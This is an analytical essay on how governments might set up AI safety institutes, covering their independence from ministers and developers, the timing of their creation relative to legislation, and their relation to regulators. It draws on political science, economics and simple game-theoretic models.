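# How to set up an AI safety body: independence, timing and its relation to regulators

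## What an AI safety body does, and three choices in setting one up

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence for serious risks, usually without enforcement powers. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all three had technical staff, a narrow remit covering the safety of advanced AI, no regulatory powers, and a home in or under a ministry for science, commerce or industry. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the initials AISI. The American one is now called CAISSI, its third name. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten countries besides Britain that have a similar body.

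*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, makes the case for such a body. Most tests of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and governments and other outsiders could not verify the results.

The systems at issue are frontier models, meaning AI models among the most capable of their time, so the boundary moves as the field advances. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines them by capability and sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that in its first year the institute looked for systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It used training compute as a rough guide and accepted that it might miss some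 risky systems. A testing body doesn't need a precise definition because it picks its models one at a time, but a legislature that wants to put duties on frontier developers has to specify who they are.

Most frontier models are general-purpose, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as able to perform a wide variety of tasks. The same model can tutor a student and help someone break into a computer network, so no single existing regulator covers everything it can do. Araujo and colleagues would leave AI's effects on medicine or transport to the agencies for those sectors, and have a dedicated body keep up with the most advanced models.

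### What a pre-deployment evaluation involves

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model before its public release. Evaluators first need access to the model. At most institutes, the developer grants this access by voluntary agreement and may withdraw it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is unrestricted and includes the ability to train the model further.

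Evaluators also need to know what the training data contained, what the company's own tests found and how the safeguards work. They need time too, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators typically get days rather than weeks.

The tests themselves vary a good deal in cost. In AISI's account they include:

- automated question sets, which a language model grades against answer keys that experts have written
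- agent tasks, where the model gets software tools and must, for example, find a hidden "flag" inside a target computer system
- red-teaming, in which specialists spend time trying to draw harmful help out of the model or to get round its safeguards
- human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search

AISI planned to run these in tiers, moving to the next tier if the results were worrying. The automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A standard round with manual work takes one to two weeks, and a full round of expert red-teaming, possibly with uplift studies, can take several weeks. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had access to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. By AISI's figures, that is enough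 time for little more than the lightest tier, unless its tools have become much faster since.

Testing time matters because failing to find a dangerous ability is weak evidence that a model lacks it. A determined user may get more out of the model through better prompts, extra training or added software, and AISI conceded that its own efforts were still far from matching what such a user could do.

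The body then reports its findings. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI uses its findings in its work with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, and the government draws on them for policy. The developer can fix a weak safeguard before release or release the model anyway. The founding paper ruled out certifying any system as "safe" or taking responsibility for release decisions.

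Reich (2025), drawing on ten months at the US institute, argued in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that developers have good reasons to agree to voluntary testing. They can say that they aren't the only ones checking their models, and they have some protection against claims after a disaster. Reich worried that the public would mistake a narrow set of tests for government certification that a model is safe.

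### Testing is one function among several

Testing produces measurements, and advising means telling ministers, regulators or companies what those measurements imply. Advising requires people who will listen, but no power over anyone. A body can test and advise as soon as it has staff and a developer willing to give it access.

Araujo and colleagues distinguish developing standards, where an institute writes methods that others may adopt, from setting them, where the text feeds into binding regulation, as in the European Union. Reich gave an example of why the technical work of developing standards matters. A legislature can easily require digital watermarks on AI output, but it lacks the expertise to write the watermarking standard, and nobody can enforce the law without one.

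Investigating incidents means establishing, after a harm or a near miss, what happened and why. An investigator needs someone to report the event, and then the developer's records. In the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Enforcement is the job of a regulator, which has legal power to set or enforce rules, compel information or stop an activity. That power matters when a developer disagrees. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the public body and the company disagree about safety. The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers over model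 access and the lack of power to restrict or halt deployment.

### Independence: from whom, and through which channels

Three groups can threaten an AI safety body's independence. Ministers may want to delay or soften an unwelcome finding, especially if their department also promotes the AI industry. Developers control the models and employ most of the experts, which raises the risk of regulatory capture, where a public body comes to favour the interests of those it oversees. Foreign governments can affect the body's access to models, because most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that 17 days passed before access resumed.

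Political scientists distinguish a body's formal independence, meaning its legal protection, from its actual independence, meaning how far it decides and publishes without outside control in practice. *The independence of regulatory authorities*, a comparison of European regulators, finds that formal independence does not always bring actual independence, and that some regulators act independently with little legal protection. Anyone assessing a safety body therefore has to look at the channels through which pressure can reach it, of which five matter most here.

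Legal form is the most visible aspect of a body's independence. A body may be a team in a ministry, an agency under one, or a separate organisation with its own statute. Practice varies widely even among ordinary regulators. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, 87% of its members' energy regulators are legally independent bodies, compared with 50% of their air transport regulators. But The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (2016) warns against relying too much on legal form, since a regulator inside a ministry can be more independent than one in a separate body.

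Appointment rules determine who leads the body and who can remove its leaders. Most regulators in the OECD's sample have legal safeguards covering appointment, dismissal and the jobs their leaders may take afterwards. Limits on later jobs protect independence from developers as much as from ministers, because an official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason to go easy on it.

A government can also influence a body less visibly, through its budget and its hiring. About a quarter of regulators need the executive's permission to recruit, according to The Regulatory Review's *Building Independent and Accountable Regulators* (2022), and over a quarter can have their budgets changed during the year without a vote of the legislature. Slow hiring approval could do as much damage as a budget cut to a body that competes with AI companies for staff. In the extreme case, a body has no budget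 line of its own. Reich recalled that Congress never authorised or funded the US institute, which started on spare money from the Commerce Department.

Companies can influence an AI safety body by controlling access to their models, a kind of influence specific to this field. A food inspector can buy the product in a shop, but outsiders can examine an unreleased model only if the company permits it or the law compels it. A body that relies on voluntary access therefore has to consider whether a critical report will lose it access to the next model. Government status helps a little. Araujo and colleagues think it has probably strengthened the institutes' bargaining position, since a company that refuses access may face stricter rules later.

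Whether anyone else learns what the body found depends on its right to publish. Developers may ask for non-disclosure agreements to protect their secrets, and ministers can also withhold information. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister, Narayan (2026), answered that the government gives no running commentary on models under test. The head of government's office can also publish what the body writes. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the Prime Minister on 29 November 2026, and the Prime Minister's Office put the letter online the next day.

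The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), which draws on a survey of 48 regulators, concludes that an agency can come under undue pressure at different points in its life, so good founding rules alone are not enough to protect its independence.

### Timing: before the law, after it, or with it

Executive creation means that a minister, a president or an agency decides to set up the body. This is fast, but a successor can undo it without a new law. A statutory footing means that an act of the legislature establishes the body and sets its duties and powers. An act takes longer to pass and to repeal.

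A government can create the body first and legislate later, if at all. AISI began this way in 2023 and still has no statute. A government can also wait for the law before creating the body. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a version of this in which a new British frontier regulator would wait for a separate bill, and ministers might hold interim powers. The body and the law can also arrive at about the same time, as in the European Union, where the AI Office opened in early 2024 and the AI Act became law the same year.

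The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" behind the choice. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Creating a testing body early seems to avoid this dilemma, because the body gathers the evidence that a good law would need. Waiting adds the expected harm and lost learning from having no working body in the meantime.

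Creating a body early also has a disadvantage. A minister can usually hire staff and sign agreements without new legislation, but cannot usually compel a private company to hand over a model. A body created before such legislation will therefore tend to depend at first on developers giving it access voluntarily, so the choice of timing also affects its independence from them.

### Four possible relations to a regulator

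- A separate technical adviser tests and explains while other bodies make and enforce the rules. The 2023 plan for AISI took this form: it was "not a regulator" and would supply evidence to the wider regulatory system.
- A unit inside the regulator does the technical work for colleagues with legal powers. The EU placed its AI safety unit within the AI Office, which implements the AI Act, as Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, describe.
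- A body can become the regulator, acquiring powers after it has built up expertise. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed an independent British regulator with AISI as its basis.
- There may be no regulator at all. The US institute has tested models under voluntary agreements while Congress has created no regulator for frontier AI.

A real case can fit more than one of these categories. Britain has regulators for medicines, finance and much else, but the Commons committee notes that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI. AISI therefore has no frontier AI regulator to advise, which in practice puts it close to the American position.

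The main argument for separation is trust. Araujo and colleagues suggest that an institute will find it easier to work with companies if it leaves the strongest state powers to others, and that it will avoid some of the procedure and politics of regulation. They also give the argument for a single agency, which is that rules written by people who test the models should be technically sounder, and outside experts would have one place to bring their knowledge. Another objection to voluntary institutes is that they may reduce support for regulation, because a government with a respected testing body can claim to be dealing with the problem. It is hard to tell whether they have had that effect, because nobody can observe what the same government would have done without its institute.

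A safety body's relation to regulators also affects dealings between countries. Araujo and colleagues ask how information about a model's abilities will flow between an institute that only does research and one housed within a regulator. A developer might reasonably hesitate to share information with the research institute if it could reach the one within a regulator.

### The evidence on these choices

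Five kinds of evidence bear on these three choices. One is theory, mostly from political science and economics, which explains why a government might deliberately create a body it cannot easily direct, and what it loses if it waits. Theory can show what follows from given motives, but not how common those motives are.

Histories of safety agencies in other industries show the order of events, and sometimes when a missing power or an overbearing ministry made a difference. There are few such histories, and they over-represent agencies that lasted long enough to attract historians. Statistical studies cover many more agencies and can test whether legal form correlates with survival or independence. But it is hard to tell from them whether legal form is the cause, because governments choose it, and a government that gives an agency a strong statute may be one that would not have interfered with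 it anyway.

The most direct evidence is the record of the AI bodies themselves up to December 2026. But that record is at most three years long, covers a handful of institutions, and leaves out much of what institutes and developers share in confidence. Proposals from inquiries, legislators and outside experts show where informed people see gaps and which remedies they think workable. Many of these people have a stake in the answer, and most of the arrangements they recommend for AI have not yet operated anywhere.

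## Theory: why a safety body might need independence, and from whom

Metzger (2011) points out in *Designing Agency Independence* that how to make an agency independent depends on what it should be independent from. Political scientists, lawyers and economists have variously worried about the government, the regulated industry, and the political opponents who help write an agency's charter.

### Governments that cannot trust their later selves

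The argument from credible commitment explains why a government might limit its own control. The political scientists Giandomenico Majone and Fabrizio Gilardi applied it to European regulators, drawing on economists' work on central banks. For a safety tester, it runs like this:

1. A government sincerely wants a long-term policy, such as the honest publication of test results.
2. At some later moment it will gain by departing from that policy, perhaps just before an election or during talks over a large investment.
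3. Outsiders can foresee that moment, so they discount the promise from the start.
4. A body that the government cannot easily direct would keep the promise anyway.

So even a well-meaning government can gain by giving up some control. *Insulating Agencies* (Barkow, 2010) gives a similar reason for the design of American financial regulators, which is that long-term economic growth often requires unpopular decisions in the short term. In 1935 Congress lengthened the terms of the Federal Reserve's governors from ten years to fourteen.

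Such a commitment is only as strong as the rule behind it. For decades the main American rule was removal protection, under which the president could dismiss the heads of certain agencies only for causes such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against that protection at the Federal Trade Commission, overturning a 91-year-old precedent (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), presidents may now remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will. An American AI regulator on the old model could therefore no longer count on this protection. The loss may matter less than it seems if, as Barkow argued before the ruling, presidents pick loyal appointees and so rarely need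 to dismiss anyone.

Commitment protects mistakes as well as good policies. AI tests go out of date quickly, so a legislature would probably do better to commit to a procedure, such as testing and then publishing the results, than to particular tests or pass marks.

### Capture by the industry

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they live under, and that it works mainly for their benefit. A policy may bring a few companies large gains while costing each of millions of voters a little. The companies will spend heavily to get it, but a voter would lose more by studying the question than by putting up with the policy. Politicians who refuse such favours to several industries make determined enemies of them, and the mild gratitude of everyone else is not enough to win office. So the policy can survive even if its total cost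 exceeds its benefits. Stigler's example was the American quota on oil imports, which by his figures cost the country at least $5 billion a year.

He also tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, and tighter where railways carried freight over short distances and so were most threatened by trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. His evidence on occupational licensing was much weaker, and he conceded that the results were "not robust".

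Later scholars kept a milder version of the theory, in which the industry always gets a hearing and anyone else who wants one has to organise. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the paper's weaknesses, and another in ProMarket (2021) describes how the strong theory gave way to one in which many interests bargain.

AI safety fits the milder version well. A few companies have a great deal at stake, while most of the people a future accident would harm don't know they would be harmed. Capture can also produce strict rules. Stigler expected industries to seek barriers against new rivals, so a large developer might welcome tests so expensive that only large developers could afford them.

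Barkow describes four routes by which an industry gains influence over an agency:

- Companies can afford to watch every decision and challenge it in court.
- They lobby and fund the legislators who oversee the agency. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the US securities regulator from 1993 to 2001, recalled constant threats of budget cuts when it pursued aggressive rules.
- Senior officials often expect to work in the industry afterwards.
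- The industry holds the information that the agency needs.

A body that only tests gives companies little to challenge in court, but it is badly exposed on jobs and information.

Barkow's remedies go well beyond protection from removal and include a source of money outside the annual budget, required expertise for appointees, limits on their later employment, and the ability to publish information that voters care about. The details matter, since the US consumer product regulator can send its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, yet it went decades without an increase. The conclusion to Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's Tobin Project volume on preventing capture adds a few more remedies, including a diverse set of independent experts and official "devil's advocates" inside agencies. In an AI institute, a devil's advocate might be assigned to argue that a reassuring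 result reflects a weak test.

Some scholars object that shielding an agency from the president leaves it more exposed to industry, because nobody elected nationally oversees it. Barkow replies that presidents also need the support of powerful industries, so their oversight may add to capture. The reply seems right, but it shows only that ministers are an unreliable defence. Bagley's *Agency Hygiene* (2010) argues that good design at the founding does little for an agency that industry has already captured, and that legislatures may take a very long time to rebuild one. This gives the founders of a new body some reason to settle its protections early.

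### Charters that opponents help to write

Barkow's remedies assume that the people designing an agency want it to work. The political scientist Terry Moe doubted this. He argued that both sides of a political fight shape the resulting agency, according to adambrown.info's notes on *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*.

The winners know that they will lose power one day, so they limit the number of political appointees, resist political oversight and push decisions into court-like procedures, even though they would "never favor" such structures "on technical grounds alone". The losers want an agency that performs badly and that politicians can influence, and they usually have enough votes to extract concessions. The resulting charter combines both sides' demands, so the agency may be slowed by the procedures its supporters added to protect it and weakened by the concessions its opponents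 won.

Some evidence supports the premise about distrust. Barkow cites a study of agencies created between 1947 and 1990, which found that Congress made agencies independent more often when the president came from the other party. That fits Moe's account of motives, but it doesn't show that the agencies then failed. The American law on consumer product safety is a closer example. Barkow recounts that its drafters included procedures to help consumers, but that industry ended up benefiting from them.

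The same could happen to an AI bill. Opponents who cannot stop it might ask that developers be allowed to contest each finding before publication, that funding expire every year, or that the safety body have access only to models above a very high threshold. Each of these could be defended as good administration, but together they could leave the body able to find out very little.

### Two goals, one of them hard to measure

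An agency can also neglect safety even when nobody is lobbying it. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) derives this from economic models of an employer who gives a worker several tasks. Overseers reward results they can measure. If two goals compete for the same effort and one is easier to measure, the agency will do too much of that one and too little of the other. This can happen even if the agency fully shares its overseers' goals, because they cannot be sure of its motives and must judge it by visible results.

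Suppose a ministry's AI unit has to attract investment and also test models for danger. The unit can measure the investment it attracts, but nobody can count the accidents its testing prevents. The goals also conflict, because an alarming report may put investors off. Biber's analysis predicts that the unit will favour investment over testing, even if the minister never tells it to.

*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* warns that the obvious remedy, splitting the agency as Congress did with nuclear power, can itself lead to neglected goals and poor coordination. A split would also leave the problem in the testing body, where the number of models tested is easier to report than the thoroughness of each test.

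Biber offers alternatives to splitting the agency. The legislature can make the hardest decisions itself or require better measures of the neglected goal. It can also let a second agency comment on the first one's decisions or veto them. A veto is more likely than comments to change the first agency's behaviour, but it leads to more disputes and litigation. An AI institute that comments on other departments' plans has the weaker of these two roles.

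### The access game

A simple repeated game shows how relying on voluntary access affects a tester's reports. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

In each round a developer has a new model and decides whether to let the tester in. Testing costs the developer *c* = 0.5 in staff time and delay. A good public report is worth *G* = 2 to it, and a bad one costs it *B* = 10. Refusing access costs *R*, which is zero to begin with. If *q* is the probability of a bad report, the developer grants access when

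(1 − *q*)*G* − *qB* − *c* ≥ −*R*, which means *q* ≤ (*G* + *R* − *c*) / (*G* + *B*).

With these numbers the limit is 1.5/12, so the developer will tolerate at most one bad report in eight. Suppose that one model in four has a serious fault and that the tester always finds it. If the tester publishes every fault, the developer expects to lose 1.5 per round and denies it access. The tester would just get access if it gave good reports to half of the faulty models.

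A tester that finds a fault can publish it or tell only the developer. Publishing has an extra public benefit, *S*, because customers and officials also learn of the fault. Suppose the developer takes one harsh report as a sign of more to come and permanently ends the tester's access. If each future round is worth *V* = 1 to the tester, and each round counts for δ = 0.9 as much as the one before it, the lost access is worth δ*V*/(1 − δ) = 9. The tester will then publish only if *S* is greater than 9. A more patient tester, with δ = 0.95, would publish only if *S* were greater than 19. Even an honest tester could reason this way, since *V* may consist entirely of the good it expects to do later.

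Softening reports also has a drawback. If the tester hides half of the faults, one good report in seven covers a faulty model. Once readers realise this, good reports lose value and the developer has less reason to seek them. This should discourage softening, but only slowly, because outsiders don't see the confidential findings and may take years to notice.

Barkow describes a similar case in American banking, where two federal agencies relied on fees from the banks and savings institutions they supervised, which could easily switch to another supervisor. The agencies competed for these institutions by overriding state consumer protection laws. AI institutes do not rely on developers' fees, but a developer that can choose among a national institute, a foreign one and a private evaluator can similarly leave one it dislikes for another.

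The law can change these payoffs in three ways:

| Legal change | Effect on the developer | Effect on the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Right of access, with a penalty of at least 1.5 for refusal | Admits even a tester that publishes everything | Loses no future access by publishing, so any positive *S* is enough |
| Guaranteed budget | None directly | Need not fear a cut after an awkward report, but may still fear losing access |
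| Duty to publish | Expects to lose 1.5 per round, so refuses if refusal is free | Can no longer soften its written findings |

A legal right of access helps most, but a developer could comply grudgingly by giving the tester only two days with a restricted version of the model. The statute would therefore have to specify how much access the tester gets and for how long.

The budget guarantee protects the tester against retaliation by ministers. If they would also respond to an embarrassing report with a budget cut worth 0.5 per round, the tester's threshold for publishing rises from 9 to 13.5. A guarantee brings it back to 9. Secure money can also pay for work that needs no permission. If such work is worth 0.5 per round and fills the time that testing would have taken, losing access does half as much harm and the threshold falls to 4.5. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals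 in the Noise*, describe examples of such work, such as collecting the conversations with AI systems that users post publicly. They consider sustained funding from outside the industry the most valuable structural step available. They also concede that much of the most telling evidence is proprietary, so outside work can only partly replace access.

A duty to publish can backfire if access remains voluntary, because a developer who knows that every fault will come out may refuse testing. Without compelling access, the tester could publish a list of refusals, which would work if being on it lowered a developer's payoff by 1.5. Araujo and colleagues' point that refusal may invite stricter rules later also concerns *R*. Or the tester could give developers time to repair a fault before the report appears. If that cut the loss from a bad report from 10 to 4, the developer would be just willing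 to accept full publication, even with no penalty for refusing. The duty would need to cover methods as well as results, since a tester can also avoid bad news by testing less thoroughly.

The game leaves out one important benefit to developers, which is learning about a fault before their customers do. A company that values this enough will admit a frank tester anyway. The model therefore describes a temptation whose strength will vary between companies and faults.

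### The case against insulation

The most principled objection to independence is democratic, since voters can remove a minister but not the head of an insulated agency. *Congressional Control of Agency Expertise* quotes the Supreme Court's warning that "the diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability". Barkow accepts that insulation sacrifices some accountability, and proposes limiting the loss by protecting an agency's funding while politicians continue to oversee its substantive agenda. The objection is weaker for a body that only measures and reports, because ministers still decide what to do, and voters can judge them better if they have seen the evidence. That reasoning is much less persuasive if the body can also block a model's release.

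A more specific worry is that intelligence agencies might share less with an outside body than with a team inside government. To judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, testers may need secret intelligence about what real attackers are trying to do and where they get stuck. Security clearances, secondments and a legal basis for sharing can make it possible for agencies to share this with an outside body. But an agency that shares by choice may also stop, so the tester would depend on the goodwill of one more organisation for access.

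An arm's-length body may also lose ministers' attention. An adviser inside the department can raise an alarm the same day, while an outside agency may send a report that nobody reads. A statute could require ministers to respond to serious findings in writing by a deadline, and give the body's head a right to meet them. That would guarantee a reply but not influence, and for urgent findings the loss of informal contact may be a real disadvantage of independence.

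Another objection is that independence can make hiring harder. A new statutory body may have to set up its own payroll, vetting and recruitment rules while AI companies are making offers to the same people. Limits on the jobs staff can take afterwards add to the difficulty. But a founding law can give the body its own pay scale and freedom to recruit, which many units inside ministries lack. Barkow notes that the US board overseeing company auditors pays its members more than the securities commissioners above it receive, and suggests higher pay as compensation for job restrictions. She would also keep the restrictions narrow, mainly barring former officials from dealing with their old agency for a time. This objection seems the easiest of the four to meet, because it is about careless drafting and the body's first year or two.

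### Separating risk assessment from risk management

A tester may also need some distance from the regulator that uses its findings. The classic discussion is the US National Research Council's 1983 report *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known as the Red Book. In the report, risk assessment means using evidence to estimate how much harm a hazard could do. For a chemical, this involves identifying the hazard, relating dose to effect, estimating people's exposure, and describing the overall risk. Risk management means deciding what to do about the risk, given costs, law and public values.

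The Red Book's committee considered putting risk assessment and risk management in separate organisations and advised against it, although people often cite the book in favour of separation. The committee wanted agencies to keep the two activities distinct in their thinking, and to publish a written assessment before deciding whether to regulate.

The argument for going further and separating the organisations is that an official who has already decided to approve or ban a product has a motive to pressure the analysts. If the analysts work in a different organisation and publish their findings before the official announces a decision, readers can distinguish the evidence from the policy choice.

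However, assessment requires many judgements that the data do not settle. In AI, someone has to decide how many hours of failed attempts to break a safeguard show that it is sound, or whether a model that helps students in a laboratory exercise would help a real attacker. A separate assessor would make these choices without having to answer for the consequences. It might also answer the wrong question. A regulator deciding whether to require a particular safeguard needs to know how the model behaves with and without it, but the assessor might provide only a general score for dangerous knowledge.

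Separating the organisations also guarantees little independence if one controls the other. Barkow points out that an agency's protections become meaningless if a politically controlled agency can veto its policies. A tester whose reports needed a ministry's approval would have the same problem. A workable division of responsibilities, whether within one organisation or between two, would let the regulator choose the questions and give the assessors the final say over methods, findings and publication.

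## Theory: founding a body before the law or after it, and what delay costs

A government that has decided whom its safety body should be independent from must also decide when to create it. It can found the body now by executive decision or wait for a law that gives the body powers. Economists and scholars of technology have studied the general problem of whether to act early with little knowledge or later with fewer options since the 1970s.

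### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, a government could still change its course, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are plain, but companies and customers depend on the technology. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by then "control has become costly and slow". Laws also change more slowly than technology, a related difficulty called the "pacing problem". *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies both ideas to generative AI, where many risks became apparent only after companies had deployed their systems widely.

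*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. Genus and Stirling list the remedies in his 1980 book, including keeping several technical options open, managing entrenchment and making experts less dogmatic. A system of many small units is easier to redirect than one with a few very large units that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI looks hard to redirect by that standard, since a handful of companies train the leading models in enormous data centres.

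The dilemma is about controlling a technology, though, and a body that only tests doesn't control anything. It adds knowledge when knowledge is scarce, and a minister can close it at modest cost if it proves unnecessary. So the dilemma is a reason to be careful with early rules, but also to start testing early.

### The value of waiting, and the reverse case

Option value is the economic term for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. Suppose that a licensing rule for AI developers would cost an unrecoverable £1bn. There is an even chance that the danger is real, in which case the rule averts £2.4bn of harm. Otherwise it averts nothing. Adopting the rule now has an average net benefit of £0.2bn.

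Suppose the government can wait a year, find out whether the danger is real, and adopt the rule only if it is. Even if £0.4bn of the harm happens during that year, waiting is worth £0.5bn on average, which is £0.3bn more than adopting the rule immediately.

Waiting loses its advantage if too much of the harm would come early. In this example, the government should adopt the rule at once if more than £1bn of the harm would fall in the year of waiting. The £0.3bn is the value of what an investigation would reveal, so waiting is also pointless if nobody is investigating. After a year, the government would face the same gamble with less harm left to avert.

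Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, analysed two opposing effects on when to adopt a pollution policy. Forcing power stations to buy expensive equipment creates sunk costs, which favour delay. Damage that nature cannot repair favours acting sooner, even before an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify the policy.

In Pindyck's basic model, the harm done by each unit of pollution changes unpredictably, and society can at any time pay a fixed sum to end emissions. Without uncertainty, it should pay once the expected harm avoided equals the cost, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Uncertainty multiplies that threshold by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that shrinks as uncertainty grows. With a 4% discount rate, no trend in the harm and volatility of 20% a year, γ is 2, so society should wait until the expected harm avoided is twice the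 cost.

That doubled trigger is better suited to rules that make a whole industry rebuild something, and applying it to a testing body would be a mistake. In Pindyck's model, society learns about the harm whether or not it acts, but much about an unreleased AI model stays unknown unless someone tests it. A testing body also has few sunk costs, since most of its budget is salaries and computing that a government can stop paying for.

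Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, centre their AI strategy on this distinction. They would avoid heavy regulation for now and build the government's ability to regulate well later. They argue that hiring scarce experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably start too late.

Their example of an early rule that would have aged badly is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. That run is only part of what the model cost, but the threshold would still have looked outdated within months, and changing it would have taken a new bill.

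Winter and Bullock also think governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on this kind of capacity because the stakes are so high. That seems too strong. A government still has to choose among many ways to prepare for advanced AI, so it needs some estimate of what each would achieve.

### Learning by waiting and learning by testing

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a case where harm may be permanent. Each sector of an economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses. If so, the damage in each sector using it is proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but people become more optimistic the longer none occurs. A sector should adopt the new technology when

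gain in current output > *μλη* × (discounted loss from being stuck with it)

where *μ* is the current belief that there will be a disaster, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would strike if it is coming, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back.

Adoption should therefore be gradual, typically slow at first and faster once people are fairly sure the technology is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which people initially put the chance of a disaster at 20%, half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and damages are one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

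Surprisingly, faster growth should mean slower adoption, because the potential damage grows along with the technology and the output lost to a short delay is small compared with very large future output. This result holds only if a disaster would do more damage than the technology is worth. If damages are small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage, and they may start in the most dangerous sectors. A separate tax for each sector would correct this. A ban on using the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date would partly correct it. But to design either one, a regulator needs some idea of where the harm would occur, and the model assumes the regulator has this knowledge.

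The model contains no agencies, but its assumption that people learn only from the passage of time matters for when to found one. With the numbers above, and an average wait of 20 years if a disaster is coming, 30 months without a disaster lower the probability people assign to one coming from 20% to about 18%. A government that spends 30 months passing a bill, and does nothing else, will learn very little from the absence of a disaster.

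Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that the case for delay depends on this assumption. Some harms show up only when people use a technology, so faster adoption reveals them sooner. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 30% chance that it also causes damage of 4 in each. The second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Adopting now loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But if that period reveals whether the technology is harmful, and society can drop it if so, the second period is worth 0.63 on average, for a net gain of 0.43.

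If society cannot drop the technology after adopting it, someone who expects it to be beneficial should adopt it more slowly than they otherwise would. A pessimist may still want a small trial.

Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", where tests can reveal a harm before anyone adopts the technology. Pre-deployment evaluations are an example. Gans's model treats the accuracy of the tests as fixed, but Gans suggests that improving it could be a fruitful policy, and a government can do so by founding a testing body. If tests would catch half of all real dangers, a clean result lowers a 20% belief that the technology is dangerous to about 11%, a much bigger change than 30 months without visible harm produces. If they would catch only a tenth, the belief falls to 18%, which is no more than those 30 months would achieve.

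Labs also miss harms that depend on how people respond. Gans's example is a social media algorithm that looks harmless at first but changes behaviour once it is widely used. An early body would therefore need to collect incident reports as well as test models. Its work need not slow the technology down. Acemoglu and Lensman note that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation can prevent misuse.

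### Early choices that become hard to change

In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice on frontier AI. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), takes no position on any particular bill. One of its eight principles is that early design choices shape what is possible later, both for the technology and for policy.

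The main evidence is the history of the internet. Engineers designed its first protocols for a small community whose members trusted each other. Researchers were warning about security by the 1970s, and a 1976 article reported 339 computer-related crimes in 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris, but policymakers dealt with incidents one at a time and did not change the network's structure. By the early 2000s far more companies and users depended on the network, and its security flaws had become hard to fix.

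From this, Bommasani and colleagues conclude that opportunities to set policy do not last indefinitely. They are uncertain whether the people most worried about AI are right, but add that if so, inaction now would be extremely harmful.

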